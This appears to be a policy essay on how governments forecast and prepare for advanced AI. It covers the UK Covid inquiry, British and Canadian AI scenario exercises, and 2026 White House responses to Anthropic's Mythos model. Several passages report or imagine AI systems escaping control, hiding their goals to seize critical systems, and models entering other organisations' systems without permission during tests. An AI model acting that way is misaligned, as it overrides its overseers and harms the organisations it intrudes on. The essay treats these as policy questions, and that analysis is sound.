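The Covid-19 pandemic tested governments on all of these points at once. In November 2025, Britain's public inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its report on the government's decisions. Hallett called the response "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*). She found a "serious failure" to "appreciate the level of risk" (RNZ, 2025), and the inquiry called February 2020 a "lost month" (Outlook India, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*).

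The lockdown began on 23 March. The inquiry used modelling to estimate that a lockdown one week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England during the first wave. A week could matter so much because cases grow about fivefold in that time if they double every three days, as they did in the United States that month.

Delay also ruled out milder measures. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports the inquiry's conclusion that Britain might have avoided a lockdown if the government had introduced voluntary distancing and isolation before 16 March. By the time ministers acted, a lockdown was inevitable. Ord fears that late action on AI will also leave only blunt measures.

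Exponential growth bias fits these findings, but the inquiry examined decisions and institutions and did not test how ministers projected the growth in cases. It also found other causes, including a "toxic" culture at the top of government. An earlier report from the inquiry, on preparations before 2020, concluded that the country had prepared for the "wrong" pandemic, and some former ministers spoke of groupthink, according to Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry*. Ministers might therefore have lacked a plan that suited the virus even if they had known how fast cases would grow.

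Ministers repeated some of their early mistakes even after they had watched cases multiply, and the inquiry called this failure to learn "inexcusable". This suggests that seeing such growth once was not enough to prevent the mistakes. Perhaps experience doesn't cure the bias, or perhaps the ministers understood the danger but worried more about the consequences of acting.

Hallett also acknowledged that ministers often had no good option and worked under extreme pressure. The estimate of 23,000 deaths depends on a model. People judging a decision years later also know which warning was right, but a minister in early 2020 could not be sure, and a lockdown over a disease that soon faded would have done a lot of harm without any benefit.

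Some of this applies to AI only loosely. Ministers could count Covid cases every day and impose a lockdown within a week, but people disagree about what to measure in AI, and useful preparations may take years. If they do, a government has to spend money long before it sees the harm. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, on preparedness, recommended a simpler emergency system and a new approach to assessing risks, both of which would also be useful in an AI emergency.

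### The same errors in the other direction

Most of these errors could make officials expect AGI too late, but they could also make a government act too early or spend its money on the wrong thing.

| Error | How it could make a government too slow | How it could make a government too hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging growth | Expecting a doubling trend to rise in a straight line | Learning to extend the doubling, and missing the point where it stops |
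| Overconfidence | Being sure that AGI is decades away | Being sure that it will arrive by 2032 |
| Believing the statement on offer | Accepting that AI progress will stall | Accepting that a rival country is about to build superintelligence |
| Ignoring the range of a forecast | Assuming nothing will happen before the median | Dropping every project that would finish after the median |
| Preferring good news | Believing that existing safeguards will work | Believing a company's promises and building too many data centres |
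| Voters' preference for relief | Putting off preparation | Rushing out a popular but badly designed law after an accident |

Friedman thinks the tendency to believe false statements may help explain why governments exaggerate threats, and why both sides in a war expect to win. He also cites the invasion of Iraq. Senior members of George W. Bush's administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks, and assumed the American military could easily stabilise the country. They acted decisively, and their confidence made the decision worse. A government convinced that China was months away from superintelligence could make a similar mistake.

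Of the errors in the table, exponential growth bias most clearly pushes forecasts in one direction, toward underestimating growth. AI forecasts since 2022 are consistent with this bias, since most of the errors about capabilities came from expecting progress to be too slow. For example, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks only by 2030. Someone could give that answer because they underestimated exponential growth or because they had good reasons to expect a slowdown, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

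The 2022 tournament also counts against this explanation, because superforecasters underestimated AI more than the domain experts did. Their general skill with probabilities evidently wasn't enough. If the main problem was a lack of knowledge about AI, two minutes of calibration training would do little to improve a minister's view of 2032.

Researchers could test the explanation directly and at little expense, because Friedman's method takes minutes and the military colleges he worked with already bring together hundreds of the officials whose views matter. A college could ask half of a class for the chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2032, and the other half for the chance that it won't. If the two averages added up to much more than 100%, the answers would depend partly on the wording of the question. The college could then give everyone the same figures on AI progress and ask a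 random half to predict the next five years in six-month steps, as Lammers and colleagues did with the virus. If those officials expected much more capable AI than the rest of the class did, and wanted to start preparing sooner, exponential growth bias would be a good explanation for the delay. If their forecasts rose but their plans stayed the same, correcting the forecasts would not be enough, and governments would have more reason to try methods such as scenario exercises, in which officials work through the decisions themselves.

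## What scenario exercises with officials show

In a scenario exercise, officials suppose that AGI has arrived, or that progress has stalled, and work out what their government would do, without having to predict when AGI will arrive. Britain and Canada have both tried this with advanced AI. The results show how officials reason about such scenarios, but there is little sign so far that the exercises changed any decisions.

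### Five futures from 32

The British government's science advisers began writing AI scenarios in 2023. In the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), they explain how they built them:

1. They listed 27 factors that could shape AI by 2030 and that nobody could predict well. They grouped these into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.
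2. For each uncertainty they described two extreme outcomes. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 32 possible futures.
3. They compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that made little sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative.
4. They wrote up each of the five as an account of Britain and the world in 2030.

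More than 70 experts contributed to the scenarios. The scenarios include no new action by the British government, so that a department could add its own policy to one and see what difference it made. None of them is largely favourable, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action.

| Future in the first set | What happens by 2030 | Closest future in the 2026 set |
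|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | AI still makes mistakes in multi-step work, and investors lose interest | Slow Burn |
| AI "Wild West" | Many developers offer moderately capable AI, and criminals misuse it faster than the authorities can respond | Open Frontier |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Fairly narrow AI automates many jobs and provokes a public backlash | Transformation Economy |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers release autonomous agents that cause accidents and help attackers | Take-Off |
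| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A company launches what seems to be AGI, and nobody can test it for every use | Take-Off |

### What happened before publication

The scenarios were written quickly because the government wanted them for its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The finished report is dated January 2024, but the government published it only in April 2025. The Government Office for Science had already published some of the work in an October 2023 paper that considered a range of futures for 2030. Still, AI can change a lot in the 15 months between the full report's date and its publication. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows more than fourfold in that time.

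Each future came with a list of "turning points in 2025" that would lead to it. The lists were published a third of the way through that year. The "Wild West" list included the worldwide sale of cheap, capable AI from authoritarian states. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already released such a model in January. The "AI Disappoints" list included investors pulling out so fast that they caused a brief financial crisis. Instead, the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025.

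The most serious problem was that the slowest scenario, AI Disappoints, had become too slow four years early. In it, AI in 2030 still struggles with complex reasoning and usually needs close human supervision. But by February 2026, the best models could, half the time, complete software tasks that take people about 12 hours. A department that tested a plan against this scenario was preparing for a future that could no longer happen.

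### The 2026 set

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) appeared on 15 June, with evidence up to at least February. The office kept the method but made the effect on jobs a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI. It sorted the futures by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. To keep the report from going out of date as quickly, it focused more on what people can still do better than AI and less on particular models.

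| Future | AI in 2030 | Jobs in Britain | A main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses mostly in junior and routine roles | A later breakthrough catches institutions off guard |
| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Many layoffs in the most exposed industries | Attackers use freely available models, and some AI systems escape control |
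| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Stable unemployment and many new roles | Some countries secretly break safety agreements |
| Transformation Economy | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Unemployment as high as in a recession | Profits go abroad and tax revenue falls |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Unemployment above recession levels | The leading AI system hides its goals and controls critical systems |

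The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have almost identical AI. In Augmented Growth, laws, habits and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, British firms automate whole jobs from 2029, and falling wages cancel out most of the expected growth. So even an official who knew the exact date of AGI would not know which of these economies to prepare for. The economists who forecast only modest growth from rapid AI progress also disagreed with AI forecasters about how a given level of AI would affect the economy.

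Augmented Growth is also new. None of the futures in the first set went mostly well, so a department could use that set to look for dangers but not to check whether a cautious policy would give up large benefits.

The authors also raised the lower limit, so even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. They score each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. Open Frontier gets only 1 for capability, while the "Wild West" scenario it replaced got 3 with much weaker AI. This is because the scores are relative to other scenarios in the same set, so they can't be compared across the two sets. The scores are also rough, since Slow Burn gets 3 in one part of the document and 2 in another for how widely developers share access to AI.

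The two futures in which progress "continues" may already underestimate its pace. In both, AI can complete tasks by 2030 that would take an experienced person a month or longer. According to the Government Office for Science, the length of software task that AI completes half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That length doubled about every three months, although the office's summary of the evidence still gives the older figure of seven months. A month of work is about 170 hours, a little under four doublings from 12 hours. AI would reach that level in early 2027 if the length keeps doubling every three months, or in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven.

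The office warns against reading too much into this measure. AI could reach a month on it and still be worse than most people at negotiation or strategy. But the gap is large enough that a department should not treat Take-Off as an unlikely extreme, especially since METR reported the speed-up at Anthropic five months after the scenarios came out.

### Testing a policy

The Government Office for Science recommends three ways to use the five futures. Officials can choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it (backcasting). They can test a policy against all five. Or they can add a shock, such as the discovery that nobody can check a general-purpose AI for every use, and see which plans depended on such checks.

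In an invented example of the second method, a ministry plans to spend four years, from January 2027, retraining office workers who lose their jobs to AI so they can move to other office jobs.

| Future | How the programme does |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | It works, but is larger than necessary |
| Open Frontier | It works, but more people need it, including some middle managers |
| Augmented Growth | It works if the courses teach people to direct and check AI |
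| Transformation Economy | It fails, because mass layoffs start in 2029 and most new jobs involve physical or face-to-face work |
| Take-Off | It fails for the same reason |

The programme fails in two futures because the ministry assumed that there would be other office jobs. It could respond by adding courses in care work and construction, shortening all courses, and preparing income support that starts automatically if unemployment passes a set level. The ministry could make these changes without agreeing on how likely Take-Off is, but it would need a view on that before doing anything expensive, such as building colleges for a million people.

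The best argument for testing proposals against a concrete situation is that a policy can sound sensible in general terms because nobody has described the circumstances in which it has to work. Many people want a rule that a human must approve every important decision an AI makes. In Take-Off, people still approve decisions, but they almost always "rubber-stamp" recommendations they struggle to understand, so the rule remains in force but no longer protects anyone. A minister who only read the rule might miss this, but would probably notice it quite soon if they had to play the approving official.

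The futures leave out new British policy, so they also can't show how other people would react to it. For example, if Britain taxed companies that replaced workers with AI, some might move abroad, and the officials running the exercise would have to think of that themselves.

### The health department's version

The Department of Health and Social Care provided the one detailed example of a department using the 2026 set. Its officials took the existence of highly capable AI for granted and decided that the important question for them was how the health system would use, govern and benefit from it. They dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows, kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended these three further into the future. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry about whether these scenarios were believable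 and what they would mean for patients, staff and the care system.

A large department was therefore willing to plan on the assumption that very capable AI will exist, which is more than most politicians have said in public. But an assumption made for an exercise is weaker evidence of belief than a budget would be. By dropping the slow futures, the department also lost its chance to find plans that rely too much on AI. For example, a hospital plan that cut training places for radiologists because AI would soon read the scans might do well in all three of the department's futures but fail in Slow Burn, where public opposition discourages the use of AI in healthcare.

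The department's account describes its method but names no policy that changed as a result. The Government Office for Science says departments have used the first set of scenarios widely and often ask for it, but gives no example of a decision it influenced. Twelve departments, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, and the government's AI Security Institute sent people to the workshops for the second set. So officials from much of the British government have at least discussed these futures.

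Officials may have found it easier to discuss an AI that secretly resists human control because the document states at the top that it is not a statement of policy, so they did not have to defend the scenario as a forecast. Von der Leyen had no such disclaimer when she said that AI would approach human reasoning within a year.

### A day in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people met in Ottawa to discuss what advanced AI could mean for national security. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Participants could report what people said but not who said it.

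Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, combined three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many countries or companies lead. With five speeds, two levels of control and three numbers of leaders, they had 30 possible futures. They picked five, choosing mainly the extreme ones because governments usually neglect them:

- AI barely improves after 2026, but people use it much more.
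- AI falls just short of AGI, and nobody knows whether a breakthrough is coming.
- Two or more rivals each control a superintelligence.
- One country or company controls the only superintelligence.
- Nobody can control the superintelligence that someone has built.

They left out a world with AGI but no superintelligence because they expected that stage to be short. But the median security practitioner in the later American survey expected five years between AGI and superintelligence, longer than a US presidential term. A government would have to make many of its most important decisions in those years, and the participants did not get to practise making them.

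The group that discussed the first future concluded that security would change completely even if AI did not improve, because more people would use it. The second group worried that people would lose the skills for tasks they had handed over to machines, including the skills needed to run infrastructure. Both points are useful to a government that doubts short timelines.

The discussions of superintelligence were less productive. Participants who imagined two rival states agreed that limits on technology exports would be necessary and would "need to be positioned carefully", but did not settle what that meant. The group that imagined the United States alone controlling superintelligence feared that a rival would attack, perhaps with nuclear weapons, before the American lead became too great. They pointed out that a rival might attack because it believed a superintelligence existed, even if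 none did.

The group that gave China sole control found no benefits, and one view was that this was "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Participants were less worried about American control, because they considered the United States an ally that shared Canada's values. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested that the practical approach would be "to hope to be on their good side". That answer exposes a serious gap in the plans of a country that depends on an ally for its access to AI. An ordinary policy paper would probably have recommended strengthening the alliance without mentioning the gap.

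The last group had to deal with an AI that nobody could control. They considered using electromagnetic pulses to destroy electronics around the world, but saw that this would cause mass starvation. Some doubted that planning would help, since people might be unable to imagine what a superintelligence would do. The group recommended prevention through international agreements, research on how to control AI, and emergency preparations such as isolated networks and stores of supplies. One participant said the emergency preparations would also be useful in other disasters, just as wheelchair ramps also help people with prams.

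In the closing session, participants asked for early warnings and measurable triggers. The American practitioners' complaints about missing procedures pointed to the same need. Cass-Beggs and da Mota record no agreement on what the triggers should be, and one day was evidently not enough to reach it. Several participants said it was the first time people with such different backgrounds had met to discuss these questions.

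### How much the Ottawa results are worth

The workshop's main conclusion was that governments should start preparing now for the whole range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance would make it irresponsible to have no plan. This argument is reasonable for plans that cost little, but it doesn't establish how much a government should spend. The 5% is only an illustration, and the discussion could not have produced such an estimate.

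The call for international cooperation is weaker evidence than it may seem. Cass-Beggs runs a programme that aims to promote international governance of AI, and participants received a paper on the futures and their implications before they met. Three of the five futures involve a superintelligence that threatens the whole world, which no country could deal with alone. Given different futures, the same 30 people might well have put domestic policy first.

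Some of the recommendations also conflict. Cass-Beggs and da Mota separate "no regrets" measures from "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one future, and suggest that governments may have to start on both as soon as possible. But one bet is to speed up the use of AI by removing regulations, in case progress stalls, and another is to agree on international limits to the overall use of AI, in case people lose their role in decisions. A government could draft both policies now, but it could not fully carry out both. At some point it would have to judge which future was more likely, which the exercise was designed to postpone.

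Their account came out in 2026, many months after the workshop. The results of the British exercise were also slow to reach people who had not taken part, though both exercises were meant to help governments keep up with AI.

### Stories written to persuade

*AI 2027* tries to do with one detailed story what the British scenarios do with five short ones. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI if it was getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on. *AI 2027* contains both a dangerous AI and a race with China, so readers may conclude either that America should slow down or that it has to win the race. *Europe 2031* also uses a story, to make European leaders picture a decline that its authors think those leaders can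 still prevent.

A story can help officials picture a year that would otherwise be abstract to them, but its detail also makes that future seem more likely than it is. In an experiment published in 1983 by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

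Take-Off has the same structure. AI surpasses experts, acquires hidden goals, deceives its developers, and gains control of critical systems, all during an arms race and while unemployment soars. If each of these six developments has a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all six is about 12% (0.7⁶). A reader who finds every step believable may think the whole story is likely even though it isn't.

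Frightening details may also make a stronger impression than hopeful ones. When researchers showed the first British set of scenarios to members of the public, participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, according to the Government Office for Science. The scenarios came with AI-generated pictures, including one of doctors during a cyberattack on their hospital.

Several contrasting futures offer some protection, since a reader can't believe all of them at once. But the British scenarios deliberately omit probabilities, and a busy official may treat all five as equally likely. A better briefing would put a forecast next to the scenarios and explain that a scenario can be a good test of a plan even if its details will almost certainly not come true.

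### How a trial could measure the effect

Neither the British nor the Canadian account compares officials who took part with similar officials who did not. Participants may call an exercise valuable simply because they enjoyed it or already cared about AI. A government could learn more by running a randomised trial.

The study would compare policy teams that each have a written plan due for review. One group would work through the scenarios in a workshop, a second would receive the same facts in a plain table without a story, and a third would review its plans as usual. Everyone would estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 both before and after. If the workshop group's estimates rose much more than the table group's, the story itself would probably be the reason, since both groups had the same facts.

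Six months later, assessors who did not know which team was in which group would compare the old and new plans. They would look for changes that commit money or people, such as a different budget, an earlier start or a trigger assigned to a named official. If 20% of ordinary reviews lead to such a change and the workshop raises the share to 40%, the trial would need about 80 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few departments have that many suitable plans, so several departments or governments would have to take part.

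The assessors would also have to check whether the new plans were better, because an exercise could persuade officials to prepare for the wrong future. Outsiders could write another scenario that none of the teams had seen, and the assessors could test every plan against it. If the workshop teams' plans did better there too, the officials would have learnt something that applied beyond the five scenarios they were given.

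## How the White House changed course in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration had to respond to a real AI system, rather than the invented ones used in the British and Canadian exercises. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company kept it from the public. About two months later, the White House, which had dismissed warnings about advanced AI, asked companies to show the government their most capable models before releasing them. The administration had heard forecasts of AGI for more than a year without doing anything similar, so a demonstrated capability seems to have influenced it more than any forecast did. Events in the following months fit this explanation less well.

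### Advisers who thought AGI was overhyped

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, and many people found it underwhelming. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that David Sacks, then Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He meant predictions of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and quickly becomes a superintelligence. He rejected them because the leading models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths, according to a longer extract in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* quotes him calling predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

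Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further, writing that the "notion of imminent AGI" had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong", according to the blog post *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*.

Sacks argued reasonably that no one company was pulling far ahead of the others, and he added that this could change. But his evidence had little bearing on when AGI would arrive, because several companies can advance quickly while staying level with one another. Krishnan's claim is harder to defend, because nothing that happened in August 2025 could have disproved a forecast for 2027, let alone one for 2032. One person replying to him pointed out that OpenAI had simply chosen to name a cheap, fast model GPT-5. Transformer made a similar point at the time, writing that GPT-5 was exactly on METR's existing trend and that its poor launch might give people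 like Sacks a false sense of security.

The administration's policy matched its advisers' views. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order, which required AI developers to share information with the government. Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) reports that Sacks was still warning in January 2026 that pessimism about AI could make America lose its lead.

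### What Mythos changed

Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small group of partners, including large technology companies and banks. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the outgoing head of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, soon afterwards called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. They warned the banks that Mythos could apparently find weaknesses in the world's software.

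NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the intelligence agencies and that the administration's tone on AI safety changed after its release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) also calls Mythos a major driver of the government's discussions, and adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber increased the concern. The administration was then in a legal dispute with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract, so it had little reason to flatter the company by exaggerating its model's abilities.

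Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. An official who had followed the trend would have expected a model this good at exploiting flaws around November 2026, but could have started preparing before April.

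Hacking is also an unusually easy danger to demonstrate. If a model's output describes a flaw in a bank's software, the bank's engineers can check whether the flaw exists, even if people disagree about AGI. The model was not on sale, so the officials still depended on Anthropic to tell them about it.

### Two weeks in May

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. NOTUS reports that Sacks, who had already left his post as AI czar, had raised concerns about how the plan would affect the industry.

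Trump signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony. The main change was to the time the government would have to examine a model, which fell from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30. In the text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the process works like this:

1. Within 60 days, several agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations.
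2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A company can ask whether a model it is developing qualifies. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The company and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their systems early.

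The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, so the public may get the model even later. Most news reports instead described the 30 days as a period before public release. The process is voluntary for companies. The order bars using it to require a licence or approval for new models, and the White House said on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

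This is the closest the administration has come to a trigger, but it is weak because companies decide whether to submit their models and outsiders can't check a classified threshold. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the NSA director's discretion could be used against companies the government is fighting, such as Anthropic.

Thirty days also leaves little time to respond. If testers find a serious problem in the third week, the government has about a week to decide what to do before the model reaches other organisations. Out of caution, Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public since April, which had already given the government more time than the order would have.

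Other parts of the order gave agencies 30 days to improve the defence of government networks and set up a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate the search for software flaws. The government also had 60 days to hire more cybersecurity specialists through its Tech Force programme. That programme had started in December and taken on only ten people by June, according to Washington Technology.

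Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety advocacy group, called the order "an immense shift" in tone from a White House that had rejected AI safety as a concern. The White House still supported rapid development. Three days later, Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of advanced AI in the military and intelligence agencies and to protect models from foreign theft, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

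### A worse summer and a weaker response

In July, the administration was considering its most ambitious idea, an independent regulator that would vet the safety of top models with help from the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The idea was based on Finra, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published that month, predicted that the companies and the administration could soon agree on such a body.

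Over the same summer, companies disclosed that their models had reached real computer systems during tests. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI reported incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Mythos had already shown what skilled people could do with a model, and these incidents showed that models could also cause trouble nobody had asked for.

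The White House circulated a draft order to create an AI regulator, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The delay suggests that visible danger alone was not enough to make the White House act.

Instead, on 29 September, Trump hosted the heads of the industry at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks developers of frontier models for four layers of control:

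- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop it from hacking systems unprompted
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

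The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open turning its measures into law later. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord makes self-regulation Washington's official response to the summer's failures. Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility". Dario Amodei signed it for Anthropic but told reporters it was only "a start".

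On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard the warnings directly might have solved that problem, if its members had been willing to overrule the executives. More internal checks would not have solved it, because the warnings already existed.

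| Measure | Risks covered | Must companies take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Safety risks of the most powerful models | Yes |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Cyberattack | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack unprompted | No |

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump also signed an order on 29 September telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". At the end of November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, planned to make the term compulsory (Bramwell, 2026, *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term*). In American government documents, "super intelligence" now covers any AI, including a chatbot that answers questions about taxes. A search of those documents for signs that officials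 expect AI to surpass people will therefore return many false matches.

The new name also explains the title of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who previously ran the SEC, leads it. Its members include Vice-President JD Vance and Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the government's head of personnel. The members report to Trump and his chief of staff, and will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations.

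The Force's job is to put the accord into practice, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own regulatory body (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The idea that stalled in the summer is therefore still possible, although companies may now act first. In late October the Force was still working out how the government should deal with AI developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

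In his announcement, Trump compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and the internet, but he gave no year for AGI and did not say what abilities the Force should expect by any particular date. The June order sets a threshold for hacking ability but also gives no date, and the accord's controls apply to frontier models whenever a company builds them. If Clayton's team proposes a regulator that takes three years to set up, the team will need a view of what AI will be able to do by late 2029, which it has not yet stated.

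### "Then they should slow down"

In September Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called for the industry to slow its work on the most advanced models. Bessent responded in an interview published on 3 October, the day before Trump announced the Force. He criticised "alarmism without solutions" and said the people at the laboratories had to accept responsibility for the risks. When the interviewer mentioned executives who wanted regulation, Bessent replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

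The reply has some merit, since nobody makes a company train a larger model. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals without reducing the danger, which is a good reason to ask for a rule that applies to all of them. Bessent accepts this reasoning about countries, saying in the same interview, "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese."

Bessent's remarks were also milder than those of Trump, who has called warnings of AI doom a hoax. Bessent had warned the banks about Mythos in the spring. In October he did not deny that the risks were real, but he disagreed with the companies about who should deal with them.

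### Talking to China

Trump cancelled the May order because of competition with China, but the two governments have also begun to discuss the dangers of AI. In September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. They discussed AI agents that escape control, and cyber or biological attacks by groups that use AI. By early October the United States was planning to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents, so that both governments could act before a problem spread. Trump had said the week before that he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

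Trump sounded more open to one in November, when he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. He said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

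The warning system is a no-regrets measure because it costs little and doesn't require either side to slow down. An unwritten promise about guardrails is worth much less, because neither government can show that the other has broken it.

### Capability set the timing

The case that demonstrated capability changed the White House's course rests mainly on timing. In January the administration's best-known voice on AI was complaining about pessimism. By late May the White House had an order ready to sign, and Mythos was the most important change in between. Forecasters also predicted earlier dates that spring, but they had done so before without affecting the White House, and the reporting on the order points to Mythos.

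Two months is fast for a government, but an order that relies on companies to volunteer is one of the quickest measures a president can produce, because it needs little money and no vote in Congress. The episode doesn't show that the government could have set up something more difficult, such as a testing agency with several hundred staff, in the same time.

The administration also seems to have given its agencies urgent work mainly on the danger it had already seen. Mythos was good at hacking, and the tests in the June order cover only hacking, so they weren't designed to detect a model that was equally good at designing pathogens. Nearly all the order's instructions with deadlines are about computer security. By the autumn the administration was considering other dangers, but through voluntary promises and diplomatic talks. The accord includes biological and chemical risks, and Bessent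 discussed biological attacks with He.

### Where forecasts may have helped

Forecasts may have influenced the White House indirectly, by preparing people and tools that it later used. Biden's officials had designed a system for sharing information about frontier models, partly because they expected much more capable AI. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that Trump's team had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Vance had also read the forecast *AI 2027* a year before Mythos, and Congress had told the Pentagon to set up a committee to consider AGI.

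This probably made the June order easier to write, but there is little sign that it made the White House want one. Vance's reading had no visible effect on policy for a year. The administration scrapped the reporting rules in January 2025 and took more than 16 months to replace them with a voluntary version, which it is unlikely to have done if it believed the forecasts. Forecasts may have mattered more at Anthropic, whose leaders had long expected dangerous models and were ready to hold one back. If Anthropic had not held Mythos back, officials might have learnt what it could do at the same time as criminals did.

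### What industry and politics explain

Industry pressure explains the policy's form better than its timing. Companies and their allies objected to the May draft, and the final order had a shorter review and a ban on compulsory licensing. The accord left enforcement to the companies. But the industry had not been asking for a new order before Mythos, so its influence can't explain why the White House wanted one.

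By September the industry was also divided. The heads of three leading companies wanted to slow down and some executives wanted regulation, but the White House provided neither. Its reluctance must therefore have had other causes as well, such as Trump's fear of losing to China and his stated dislike of regulation. The congressional elections may have contributed to the accord, which came five weeks before the vote, when a president would have liked to appear in control after a summer of alarming news.

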